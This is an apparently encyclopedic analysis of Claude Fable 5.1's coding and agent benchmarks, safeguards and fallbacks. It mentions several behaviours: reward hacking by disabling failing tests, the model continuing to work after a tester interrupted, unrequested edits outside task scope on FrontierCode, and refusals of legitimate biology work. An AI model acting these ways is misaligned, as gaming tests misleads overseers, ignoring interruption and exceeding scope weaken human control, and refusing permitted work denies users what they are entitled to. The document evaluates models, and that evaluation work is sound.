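# Claude Fable 5.1 on Coding and Long-Running Agent Work

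## What Fable 5.1 is and what Anthropic claimed for it

Claude Fable 5.1 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write prose and computer code. Anthropic, an American AI company, released it on 1 September 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*, the tiers of Anthropic's Claude models are, from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, called Fable 5.1 and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work". Much of the pitch was about long jobs in which the model works as an agent, repeatedly calling tools such as a terminal or a file editor and acting on the results.

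### How a coding agent works

On its own, a language model can only take in and produce text. A separate program, the harness, opens files and runs programs for it, and supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for programmers, and GitHub (2026) began offering Fable 5.1 in a rival harness, Copilot, on launch day. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, so a test score measures the model and harness together.

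Suppose a developer finds that an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and asks an agent to fix it. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, along with standing instructions and a list of the tools it may call.
2. The model reasons about the request and replies with a tool call, perhaps a search of the code for the word "charge".
3. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the transcript.
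4. The model reads the longer transcript and picks its next call: open a file, change a function, run the shop's tests.
5. The loop repeats until the model replies with an ordinary message and no tool call, which the harness treats as the end of the job.

An unattended run is a stretch of work in which nobody steps in. It can last two minutes or most of a day. Kaji, who tests new models for the Japanese internet company Rakuten, left the earlier Fable 5 to finish tasks while he slept, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

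Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and Anthropic charges developers by the token. The model has no memory between turns, so the input for each turn includes the whole transcript so far. Anthropic stores the part already processed and charges less to reuse it, which is called a cache read, than to process new input. In very long sessions, cache reads make up most of the bill.

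The context window is the most text that a model can take into account at once. For Fable 5.1 it is one million tokens, which *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's reference page for the model, estimates at about 555,000 words. Large codebases can be much bigger than this. Anthropic reported in June that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 on a codebase of 50 million lines, which would fill Fable 5.1's window fifty times even at one token a line. An agent in such a codebase has to search it and open only a few files. When the transcript grows too long, the software running the agent can summarize the older part, which developers call compaction.

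The effort setting controls how much the model reasons about a request, in five steps from low to max. Anthropic set the default to high in Claude Code and to medium in its chat app and in Cowork, its tool for office work. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's advantage over Fable 5 is widest at the higher settings, so a score at max effort can reflect a slower and more expensive setting than the one developers get by default.

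An agent can also start subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each do one part of the job and report back. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* recommends using subagents to get through a lot of material quickly. The lead agent then has to rely on their reports about work it has not seen.

### Why long tasks are hard

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and about a 5% chance of completing 300. Real work can go better than this, because an agent that runs tests can catch a mistake and undo it. It can also go worse, because later steps build on any mistake the agent misses, which makes further mistakes more likely. Anthropic's Cowork guide gives the example of a budget in which the model misreads one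 spending rate early on and the error carries into every later projection. In software, an early wrong guess about what a function does can affect every file the agent writes later.

Early details also get lost. An instruction in the first message, such as "leave the billing tables alone", may be followed by hours of search results and test logs, and a compaction summary may drop it. Anthropic evidently expects developers to manage some of this themselves, since its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes advice on compaction summaries, task completion and keeping the model within the scope of a request.

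The agent must then judge when it is done. The best available signal is usually that the tests pass, but an agent can achieve that by disabling a failing test. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It is especially troublesome after an unattended run, because the developer returns to a confident message and a lot of unread code.

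### The launch claim

Anthropic's broadest claim in the announcement is that Fable 5.1 "sets a new standard" in coding, knowledge work and problems that take a long time to solve. It supported this with a table of results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), comparing the model with Fable 5, Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also wrote that at low or medium effort, Fable 5.1 gets results similar to or better than Fable 5's for much less money, and that it avoids shortcuts and fixes the root causes of bugs.

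Anthropic's own text in the announcement does not mention building whole applications or reviewing whole codebases. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which resells the model, made the closest claim the same day. AWS (2026) told customers that Fable 5.1 "can own more of a software project on its own". As examples, it listed sessions of several hours spent on building features "across an entire codebase", reviewing code and making software run faster. It added that the model reports when it is stuck instead of claiming success, and is less likely to disable a failing test. Anthropic's developer documentation lists similar tasks: features that touch many files, large refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does), migrations, debugging, and code review over sessions of several hours.

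These claims are narrower than they first appear. "More of a software project" is a comparison, so a model could meet it and still need a lot of help to finish an application. In the AWS sentence, "across an entire codebase" describes the features, while code review, the next item in the list, has no stated size. Neither company gave a success rate for any of this work. A single rate would not be enough for code review anyway, because a useful reviewer needs both recall (the share of known problems it finds) and precision (the share of its comments that someone judges valid). A reviewer that flagged every line would have perfect recall, but too few of its comments would be valid for it to be useful.

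Anthropic's advice to developers was also more restrained than its headline. In the documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote "For most workloads, start with Claude Opus 5" and recommended the new model for demanding reasoning, long agent work, and cases where Opus 5 at higher effort still falls short. Opus 5 cost half as much per token. The advice is consistent with the launch claim, which is about the hardest work, but it means that Fable 5.1 justifies its price only if it succeeds on long jobs where Opus 5 fails. An improvement over Fable 5 alone would not show that. Anthropic's *Models overview* later repeated the advice with Opus 5.5 in place of Opus 5.

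### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with them. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

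The safeguards use classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests in risky fields and block or redirect them. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model can take over, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Fallbacks are automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who connect their own software to the model have to set them up or handle a refusal.

Programmers encounter Fable 5.1's safeguards mainly in security work. The model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's original safeguards did not permit, but Anthropic still redirects requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests (authorised break-in attempts) or scan compiled programs for weaknesses. The company expected the cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often than before in an average Claude Code session. It acknowledged in the system card that they were still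 more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

In a long session, the harm from a fallback goes beyond one weaker answer. Earlier Claude models cannot read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 has recorded, so the substitute model works without it for as long as it is in use.

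Fallback also complicates the scores. In most of the launch benchmarks, when the safeguards stepped in, Opus 4.8 did the cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 did the biology tasks. On one test of computer use, an intervention counted as zero. Fable 5.1's scores can therefore include another model's work, and Anthropic thought the effect probably lowered them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of engineering at the command line, Mythos 5.1 scored about five points higher than Fable 5.1. Mythos scores are the better guide to what the underlying model can do, though paying customers get performance closer to the Fable scores.

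### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 arrived in the middle of a crowded half-year:

- 9 June 2026: Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It said even then that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task.
- June to 1 July: Anthropic suspended access to both models and later restored it. Noqta, a site that published a programming tutorial for Fable 5, dates the full return to 1 July and attributes the suspension to export controls.
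- 24 July: Anthropic released Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
- 1 September: Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- By 21 November: Fable 5.2 had taken over, at a lower price. On its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company still recommended Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday coding.

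Fable 5.1 was the newest model in Anthropic's top tier for less than three months. Anthropic's claim of a "new standard" described the field as of 1 September, and the scores behind it date from that month.

### Three kinds of evidence

Anthropic ran most of the system card's evaluations itself and generally took the figures for other developers' models from their published results or from public leaderboards. It chose which tests to report and how to run its own model, while a rival's figure may come from a different harness or effort setting. It is hard to say how much this distorts the comparison, and the effect probably varies by test. One reassuring check is Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at the command line. Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's set-up, against 30.0% and 21.4% on the public leaderboard. Both differences are within the margin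 of error, so a three-point gap between two models on that test may also be noise. A more serious limit is that Anthropic conceded its automated audit of the model's behaviour gave less visibility into very long contexts and into several agents working together, which are the conditions in which an unattended run is hardest to supervise.

Customers' statements come closer to real work, but Anthropic chooses which ones to publish. At the launch of Fable 5, it called its customer quotations "a selection". The most striking statement in the Fable 5.1 announcement comes from the investment firm Millennium, where the model found the cause of a rare crash that engineers had been unable to explain for several years. This is impressive if it happened as described, but it is one success, with no count of the bugs that the model failed to explain. At the Fable 5 launch, Stripe described a one-day migration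 that would have taken a team more than two months by hand, but the two-month figure is an estimate because no team did the work that way. GitHub, which resells the model, reported "strong performance" on long coding tasks in its internal testing but gave no figures that anyone could check.

Anthropic does not select the results of outside tests, and these tests reveal faults that a launch page leaves out. Testers at the media company Every found that, at the extra-high setting, Fable 5.1 sometimes kept working when one of them interrupted to ask what it was doing. Outside tests also have weaknesses, mostly small samples and conflicts of interest. *Fable 5.1 review* (Flores and Vijay, 2026) presented launch-day results for CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review and so has both expertise in the job and a stake in how people see it. The trial covered only 45 tasks, so a pass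 rate near one half has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested the model before release, so its access depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

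## Terminal-Bench 4.0: engineering tasks at the command line

Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark of tasks that an agent does at the command line, the text interface programmers use to control a computer. Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the first release in May 2025, and version 4.0 followed in August 2026. Anthropic listed terminal work among the areas where Fable 5.1 had improved most over Fable 5.

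### How a task works

A task consists of a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment with the files and programs for the job) and a set of tests. The agent works in the container until it stops or runs out of time. Software then copies the agent's files into a second container and runs the tests there, and the attempt passes or fails as a whole. According to Terminal-Bench, testing in a separate container blocks many forms of reward hacking and lets the organisers regrade old work when they correct a test.

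In one task from Terminal-Bench-Science, a sister benchmark in the same format, the agent must classify 40 meltwater lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* says the agent works from satellite observations from the melt season and an expert's written labelling rules. It must load the data, turn the rules into a working procedure, resolve the doubtful cases and submit a complete set of labels. Code that runs without errors can still fail the tests if it misapplies the rules.

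The 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 extend well beyond ordinary software to computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making programs run faster on graphics chips. Agents hand in database snapshots, chip designs and musical scores. They do most of this work by writing code, but a model can also fail because it gets the physics wrong.

Agents may use the internet but are told not to look for solutions to the task. Terminal-Bench found this instruction "surprisingly effective", though it later removed two tasks because solutions had become public. Memorisation is probably a small problem for Fable 5.1 because its training data ends in June 2026, a month before most of the current tasks came out as version 3.0. However, contributors develop tasks publicly, so some drafts may have been online earlier.

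### What changed from version 2.1

By the summer of 2026, version 2.1 could no longer separate the best models. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 85.0%. Fable 5.1 averaged a little over eight minutes per test, so version 2.1 also provided little evidence about performance on long tasks.

In July, Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the 89 old tasks with 74 harder ones. Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8%, and its lead over the older Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points.

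Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a repaired version of 3.0, with no new tasks. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach, and fixed 19 tasks with unclear instructions or unreliable tests. It removed eight others: two that all the latest models always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems.

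These repairs raised Fable 5's score on the public leaderboard from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 34.4% to 37.3%. The two models had been nearly level, and Fable 5 now led by about seven points. The longer time limit and the removal of refused tasks may both have helped Fable 5 more than Sol. The size of a Claude model's lead over Sol therefore depends partly on the version of the benchmark.

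### The launch scores

Anthropic tested its models in Claude Code at max effort, in "bare" mode. It ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each task and the other three Claude models 15 times. It took Sol's figure from the public leaderboard, which used OpenAI's harness, Codex, also at max effort. The last column below shows the leaderboard as of October, from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*.

| Model | Launch score | Attempts at launch | Public leaderboard |
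|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 | not listed |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 | 57.9% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 | 53.9% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | from leaderboard | 37.3% |

Fable 5.1 ranked first among the generally available models in Anthropic's launch comparison. Newer models have since scored in the mid-60s, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*.

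Anthropic reported a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each Claude model's score. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to stray by chance. With an error of 1.6 points for each of two models, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.3 points (the square root of the sum of the squared errors). Fable 5.1's 13.8-point lead over Fable 5 is about six times that, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. Its 18.5-point lead over Sol is also far outside the margin of error, although the two models ran in different harnesses.

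The lead over Opus 5 is much less secure. It is 3.5 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they treat a difference as real. The data are consistent with Fable 5.1 being anywhere from one point behind to eight points ahead. The public leaderboard shows a similar lead of four points, with Opus 5 running one effort step below max. This makes a small true advantage more likely, but the leaderboard has wider margins of error and uses the same 66 tasks.

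Anthropic's error figure of 1.6 points probably does not cover a further source of uncertainty, the choice of tasks. The figure is almost exactly what the textbook formula gives for 990 independent attempts. But 15 attempts at one task are not independent evidence about engineering in general, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge will tend to fail all 15. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 could easily rank in a different order on another 66 tasks of the same kind.

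This benchmark does little to help a developer choose between the two models, because a lead of this size is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 succeeds on tasks the cheaper model fails.

### Why Fable 5.1 scored below Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 8.6 points, more than three standard errors. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so the underlying model seems to be better than Opus 5 at this work, and Fable 5.1's safeguards are probably why its advantage is smaller.

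The cyber safeguards work in two stages. A simple detector first checks the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reviews the flagged conversation, along with the detector's result, and decides whether to block it. If it does, Opus 4.8 takes over on most interfaces. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired consistently on all its cybersecurity tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them.

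Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests engineering rather than security, but some ordinary engineering resembles security work. When an agent takes apart a file format or studies how a program uses memory, a classifier may mistake this for preparing an attack. Once Opus 4.8 takes over, the chance of success drops sharply, because it scored only 23.6% on the public leaderboard.

By a rough calculation, this would have to happen in about one attempt in seven to produce the 5.1-point gap. The calculation assumes that Opus 4.8 does those attempts from start to finish at its usual success rate, which lowers expected success on each by 60.9 − 23.6 = 37.3 points. Dividing 5.1 by 37.3 gives a share of about 0.14. The true share would be higher if Opus 4.8 usually took over late, after Fable 5.1 had done much of the work. It would also be higher if many of the flags concerned biology, since those requests go to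 Opus 5, which scores almost as well as Fable 5.1. The gap is only about two standard errors, so the real loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to ten points.

The gap between the previous pair was smaller, with Mythos 5 at 45% and Fable 5 at 42%. The same calculation again gives about one attempt in seven. As the main model improves, each handover to the same fallback model lowers the score by more, so the gap can widen even if the classifiers flag no more attempts than before.

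The Fable 5 system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 hit a refusal, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 on its own scored 82.7%. If Opus 4.8 had done a random fifth of the tasks from start to finish in place of Mythos 5, the score would have been about one point lower than Mythos 5's, but Fable 5's was 3.7 points lower. The difference could be due to chance, the flagged tasks may be ones where Opus 4.8 is unusually weak, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting afresh.

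### What the safeguards do to a session

Most programmers trigger the safeguards far less often than these benchmarks do. In June, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions had a fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That is less than a quarter of the rate in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test. The benchmark has more low-level and scientific work than typical programming, so its five-point gap probably overstates the loss for someone building a website and may understate it for someone who works on operating systems.

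Anthropic expects about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5, whose rate was already fairly low. This forecast does not give the chance that a particular long session will run without interruption. Part of the expected drop comes from allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The rest should come from fewer false alarms on defensive work, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. To check this, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did. Axios reported an expected drop of 85% for medical and biology questions.

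Long sessions are more likely to be interrupted because a classifier has more chances to fire. Anthropic also weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agent tasks, reasoning that these make large-scale abuse possible. The clearest figures come from ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on it, mainly to compare teams of agents with a single agent, Opus 5 took over at least once in 72% of runs but handled under 1% of all turns. This is a large improvement on Fable 5, for which Anthropic published no ProgramBench score because the classifiers blocked the central task.

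The effect of an interruption depends on the set-up. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reported that in June Claude Code recorded the switch to another model in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Someone who returned to a finished job could have missed that a weaker model had written part of it. If developers had not set up a fallback, a refusal could stop an unattended run.

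LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports 10,552 attempts at biological tasks on launch day. The model refused every long-horizon task in the set. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the analysis had begun, typically after four commands. On one benchmark, the refusal rate was 16.8% in Claude Code and 49.3% in a harness called Pi. LatchBio nevertheless found the model's reasoning better than Opus 5's in several of the tasks it completed. It advised users to enable a fallback to avoid losing their progress. These results cover a single day in a field that Anthropic guards closely, and Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time.

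### Terminal-Bench-Science

Fable 5.1's largest lead at launch was on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 tasks that researchers drew from their own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. One task is to write a formal proof of a mathematical inequality in the proof-checking language Lean, and another is to locate a real crack in a structure using a computer simulation. The organisers received 920 proposals and approved 464 for development, according to Terminal-Bench, but most did not pass review. The organisers exclude open-ended work such as forming hypotheses, because every task needs an answer that tests can check.

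This test requires scientific knowledge as well as coding skill. It is relevant to long-running agent work because the agent has to plan an analysis, write the code, notice when a result looks wrong and deliver finished files without help. The tasks are also large. On the public leaderboard, Fable 5.1 used 3.8 billion tokens for three attempts at each task, or about 18 million per attempt. Most of those tokens presumably came from the model rereading its own transcript, but the total still suggests that each attempt took many steps.

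Anthropic again used Claude Code in bare mode at max effort, with 10 attempts per task for both Fable models and 12 for Opus 5. Sol's figure comes from the leaderboard.

| Model | Launch score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 40.0% |
| Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The standard error is 3.5 to 4.5 points, about double that of Terminal-Bench 4.0, even though the number of attempts is similar. Anthropic says this is because a given model solves two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Further attempts at the same tasks therefore add little information, and most of the uncertainty comes from which 70 tasks are in the set. For users, this pattern also means that rerunning a failed job will often not help. Even with the larger error, the 23.6-point lead over Opus 5 is about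 four standard errors.

There are two reasons to doubt the size of that lead. The first is how the organisers chose the tasks. In their call for contributions, they aimed for leading models to solve only 10–20% of tasks at release, and the reviewers calibrated difficulty against Opus 5 and Sol. Tasks that those two models could solve easily were therefore less likely to be included. Fable 5.1 was not used for this calibration, so it could score higher than Opus 5 merely by having different weaknesses. This probably explains some of the 23.6 points, but it is hard to say how many.

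The second is the public leaderboard, where Fable 5.1 scored 40.0%. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5 closely matched the leaderboard, but its figure for Fable 5.1 is 12.6 points higher. Both runs used the same tasks, harness and effort setting, and a difference this large is probably not due to chance. Biology safeguards don't appear to be the main cause, even though LatchBio's results made them a plausible one and 19 of the 70 tasks are in the life sciences. Refusals in biology should lower the life sciences score relative to other fields, but Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at 38.6% there, about the same as its 37.3% in the physical sciences and 37.5% in the Earth sciences.

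Bias against Anthropic also seems unlikely, since the company supplied credits for the leaderboard runs and one of the benchmark's three leaders, Ludwig Schmidt, works at both Stanford and Anthropic. The cause may be a difference in set-up that neither side has described. The improvement still looks real, because Fable 5.1 scores ten points higher than Opus 5 on the leaderboard and nearly twice as high as Fable 5, but 40% is the safer estimate of what an outside user would have got.

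## Changing existing code: SWE-bench Pro, FrontierCode and CursorBench

Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can produce a working result. Programmers usually also have to fit their work into software that other people wrote, which means finding the right place among thousands of files and following the project's conventions without breaking anything else. Anthropic reported Fable 5.1's results on five benchmarks that test roughly this. Fable 5.1 was well ahead of Fable 5 on the benchmark with the longest tasks, slightly ahead on two and slightly behind on another.

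| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.6% | 79.2% | 80% | 81.2% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | – | – | – | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | – | – | 53.5% | 50.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | – | – | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (scale of 0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| CursorBench 3.2.0 | 67.2% | 70.0% | 70.5% | 73.4% |

A dash marks a score that Anthropic did not state in its write-up.

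### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, made SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench. Each task is based on a past change to a real software project, chosen from changes that came with new tests (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The agent receives the project as it stood before the change and a description of what to build. It passes if the new tests succeed and the old ones still do. The full set has 1,865 problems from 41 repositories (a repository is a project's code together with the record of its changes), according to the paper's abstract. Eleven repositories supply the public tasks, 12 are held back, and 18 belong to startups that gave Scale access.

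Anthropic describes the tasks as large changes spread over several files, while Datacurve, which makes the competing test DeepSWE, describes them as single-file changes averaging 120 lines of code. Datacurve has an interest in making the tasks look small, but a change of 120 lines is much smaller than a whole application.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.2 points higher than Fable 5, a difference of about nine tasks if Anthropic used the public set of 731. Anthropic did not say which set it used. It averaged five attempts per task but gave no margin of error. A lead this small is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5.

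In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's public tasks are broken. Of the 286 tasks that software flagged as suspicious, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Most of the faults make correct work fail, because the tests require details that the description omits or because the description is misleading. In other tasks, the tests check too little, so unfinished work passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

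OpenAI had a motive to find fault with the benchmark, because its GPT-5.6 Sol scores far below the Claude models on it. OpenAI published the audit as it released Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. But a critic had described similar faults in February, when OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. The critic used Claude to check 100 random tasks and found that thin tests were the most common problem. One task comes from a project whose developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark still uses the old tests, so an agent that gets the logic right fails.

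OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the highest honest score. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, including 9.4% where the main fault was tests that checked too little, which doesn't lower scores. That leaves 24.7% in which correct work may fail. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 75%. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all scored higher, so if they ran on the public tasks, they must have passed some that the engineers considered unfair. Fable 5.1 would have passed at least about 24% of those unfair tasks.

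The models may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code. They may also have had access to the real solutions, since the projects' histories are public. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied fixes from the project history.

Anthropic also ran two related tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages, Fable 5.1 scored 89.1%, Fable 5 86.6% and Opus 5 89.5%. On SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots and design mock-ups to the problem descriptions, Fable 5.1 scored 54.7%, Fable 5 54.1% and Opus 5 59.4%.

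### DeepSWE v1.1

Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch, so there is no public fix for a model to remember or copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, says the tasks cover 91 open-source repositories in five programming languages and that agents work without internet access. Datacurve's solutions average 668 lines, more than five times the average it gives for SWE-bench Pro. Hand-written programs check what the finished software does, regardless of how the code is written. Version 1.1 keeps the same tasks but grades the code in a clean environment and drops some unreliable tests, according to *DeepSWE v1.1*, a Hacker News copy of Datacurve's announcement.

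Anthropic reported a DeepSWE score of 67.4% for Fable 5.1, averaged over five attempts, and left the benchmark out of its summary table. Scores published elsewhere suggest that Fable 5.1 was not ahead. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a page that collects published scores, lists 72.7% from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, presumably for Sol. It also lists 68.8% from a table Anthropic published on 24 July, the day it released Opus 5, presumably for Opus 5. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so the choice of tasks could easily move a score by four points. The 1.4-point gap to Opus 5 therefore means very little, and the 5.3-point gap to Sol is weak evidence at most that Sol did better.

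Anthropic attributes the result to hidden tests that often assume one particular solution. When it read the failed attempts, it found that Fable 5.1 had handled some ambiguous tasks more thoroughly than required, for example by raising an error on invalid inputs, and that the tests had rejected this sound work. This is plausible even if the checking programs test only behaviour, because raising an error is a behaviour. But Anthropic did not say how many tasks this affected, or whether Opus 5 and Sol lost points in the same way.

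### FrontierCode: would the project accept the change?

Code can pass its functional tests and still be insecure. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) tested the model for the security company Endor Labs, running it in Claude Code on real-world tasks. Its code passed the functional tests on 87.2% of the tasks but the security tests on only 37.4%.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether a project would accept an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, wrote tasks for 36 repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. The full set, called Extended, has 150 tasks, and the hardest 100 make up the Main set.

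The instructions are deliberately brief, about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. The changes are smaller than DeepSWE's. What makes the tasks hard is the standard the changes have to meet, which the graders check in several ways:

- Hidden tests check that the change works. If a good solution uses different function names or error messages from the ones the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together.
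- Ordinary commands check that the project still builds, that nothing else has broken and that the formatting follows the project's rules.
- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they have to fail. A test that passes while the bug is still there does not detect the bug.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change. For some tasks, a language model also checks that the edits stay in the right part of a file.
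- A language model reads the change and grades its quality against criteria that the maintainer wrote.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop the maintainer from accepting the change, and a change that fails even one scores zero. A change that passes every blocker scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. No attempt can score more than 100%, so Fable 5.1's score of 50.9% on Main means that at least 50.9% of its attempts passed every blocker.

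One published task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows how strict this can be. The agent must write a helper function that prints warnings, and use it everywhere the program prints one. Opus 4.8 consistently got this nearly right, but for warnings that ran over several lines, it used the helper only for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed where the helper sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the attempt scored zero.

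Whether a change is good enough to accept is partly a matter of taste, and Cognition tried to limit the resulting errors. Each task's creator tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a different kind of valid solution to see if the grader would wrongly reject it. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task. The company says FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than other leading benchmarks, although elsewhere in the same post it applies that figure only to wrongly accepted solutions. It keeps the tasks private to stop answers leaking, so outsiders cannot check most of this. Cognition is also an Anthropic customer, and its head of research praises Fable 5 in an interview Anthropic published.

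Fable 5.1's results here are the oddest of the five because its scores peaked at medium effort and fell when it reasoned for longer, while Fable 5's kept rising up to the extra-high setting. Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at low and medium effort, but lower at high effort and above. With so few tasks, the difference between the two models' best scores, 2.6 points on Main and 1.3 on Extended, could be chance. The fall at higher effort is harder to attribute to chance, and it affects ordinary users because high is the default setting in Claude Code.

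Anthropic attributes the fall to the scope check, which counts a change to a file outside the task as a failure even if the change is useful. The share of correctness criteria that Fable 5.1 met kept rising with effort, but the model also made more small, unrequested changes. For example, it added a comment to a neighbouring file, edited a documentation page, or set up a new automated check when it could have reused an existing one. The explanation fits the pattern, but Anthropic did not say how many attempts failed this way.

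A zero probably overstates the harm in many of these cases, because a reviewer can delete a stray comment in seconds. But someone has to read every extra edit, and that time adds up when an agent has worked for hours without supervision. Anthropic reduced the problem in its tests by telling the model to be brief and avoid unnecessary comments and documentation, but the scores it reported are from runs without that instruction.

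### FrontierSWE v2 and CursorBench

FrontierSWE v2, made by the company Proximal, has by far the longest tasks of the five. An agent gets up to 20 hours for each of 34 tasks, and Anthropic says the strongest models often use nearly all of that time. Some tasks start from existing software, such as translating the physics program Quantum Espresso from Fortran into Rust. Others are closer to research, and Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* mentions decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather forecasting model. Proximal runs every model at max effort in the same harness. It gives partial credit and averages five attempts per task.

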